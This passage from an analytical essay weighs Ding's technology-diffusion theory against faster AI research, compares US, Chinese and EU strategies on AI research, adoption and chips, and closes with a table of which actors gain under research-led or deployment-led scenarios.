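Faster AI research could weaken Ding's argument, partly because a short lead in time would mean a larger lead in technology. The follower in the calculation does well partly because its AI is only somewhat worse. If the leader's AI added 500% where it was in use, a follower using its weaker AI in half of its economy would be far behind. The follower could recover by copying, but the leader would have the advantage until then.

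AI could also help with its own diffusion. It has always taken a long time to train the engineers, trainers and consultants who introduce a new technology. Capable AI systems could do much of their work, and a country with enough chips could run millions of copies. Diffusion would then depend less on a long tradition of technical education and more on access to chips and models. The country that led in research might also become the fastest at diffusion.

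But AI can't remove every cause of delay. Hospitals need approval for new treatments, and factories need new equipment. People may also resist automation. Erdil and Barnett expect disruptive automation to change public opinion profoundly before AI transforms growth. Displaced workers could persuade a government to slow adoption at home even while its companies lead in research.

The argument also depends on what kind of power a country wants. Ding's theory is about long-run economic strength, which still requires AI to spread through factories, offices and public services. A country doesn't need wide adoption to break into another's computer systems, because a small agency with a superior model may be enough. Faster AI research would therefore challenge Ding's conclusions more for a contest lasting a year or two than for one lasting twenty. It would overturn his conclusions about the longer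 contest only if the leader could keep rivals from copying its AI long enough to rebuild much of its own economy around it.

### How the United States, China and the EU divide their efforts

American companies invest more in frontier research than companies in any other country. Downing reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that most of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 were for research. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to competitors if it doesn't. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers adoption but concentrates on faster innovation, more data centres and exports of American AI.

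The Chinese government puts more emphasis on using AI. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Chinese developers also release many of their best models for anyone to download, which helps domestic firms adopt them cheaply. At first sight, this is the strategy that follows from Ding's theory.

Ding himself is less impressed, describing China in EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024) as a fast follower in AI and rejecting the belief that it was about to overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* presents his finding that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest. These judgements predate AI Plus and the agents of 2026. China may also find it easier to meet its targets for 2027 and 2030 than to benefit from them,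 because a firm can count as using AI without becoming more productive.

Access to chips limits China under either view. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter after October 2026 assumes no revenue from data centre computing in China. Stewart summarises an Epoch AI estimate that for every $1,000 of final spending in China, $15.20 goes to chip makers, compared with $5.70 in the United States. An interruption in chip supply would therefore raise costs more in China, including in the industries that China wants AI to improve.

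The European Union has no developer at the level of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its Apply AI strategy of October 2025 promotes adoption in sectors such as health care and manufacturing, with about €1 billion of funding. The EU also plans "gigafactories", large computing centres that will cost tens of billions of euros in public and private money. Adoption may be Europe's better prospect, but much more of the planned spending is on computing capacity. That capacity could serve European deployers as well as research, and it would give deployers some protection if American cloud companies kept their chips for themselves.

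Europe also has a scarce asset of the kind Teece describes. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. This gives European governments bargaining power if AI progress depends on building many more chips. It would help them much less if AI progress accelerated quickly on existing chips.

### Who gains in each case

The table compares three cases. In the first, automated research puts one developer well ahead without many more chips. In the second, developers have similar models, and AI progress depends mainly on sales and new chips. In the third, research speeds up, but developers need customers' money and more chips to sustain the faster pace.

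| Actor | Research loop dominates | Deployment loop dominates | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The leader gains most, if others can't copy it quickly. Followers risk losing customers and investors. | Competition holds down profits, and the cheapest or most reliable seller does best. | A few developers with large revenues and strong research pull ahead of the rest. |
| Holders of compute | Owners of uncommitted chips gain quickly. A new design could make existing chips less valuable. | They gain for as long as demand grows faster than efficiency. | They gain most, because researchers and customers compete for the same chips. |
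| Distributors | They lose bargaining power to the leader, unless they own its model. | They gain from bundles and defaults, because models are similar. | They can charge developers that need revenue, but have to offer the best models. |
| Deployers | They depend on whether the leader sells its best model, and at what price. | They get low prices and a choice of suppliers, but competition passes much of the gain to customers. | Older models get cheap, while the best stay expensive. Firms that adapt quickly gain for a time. |
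| United States | Gains most, especially in cyber operations and other fields that need little adoption. | Has the advantage in chips, but could lose ground if its firms adopt AI slowly. | Gains most if it leads in research and also spreads AI through its economy. |
| China | Falls behind unless it can copy the leader's methods and run them on the chips it has. | Can gain from wide adoption of cheap open models, if it gets enough chips. | Can follow closely, but a shortage of chips slows both research and use. |
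| European Union | Depends heavily on access to foreign models. | Can gain through its existing industries if they adopt AI quickly. | Can bargain with its chip-making machines and its large market, but still buys most of its AI abroad. |
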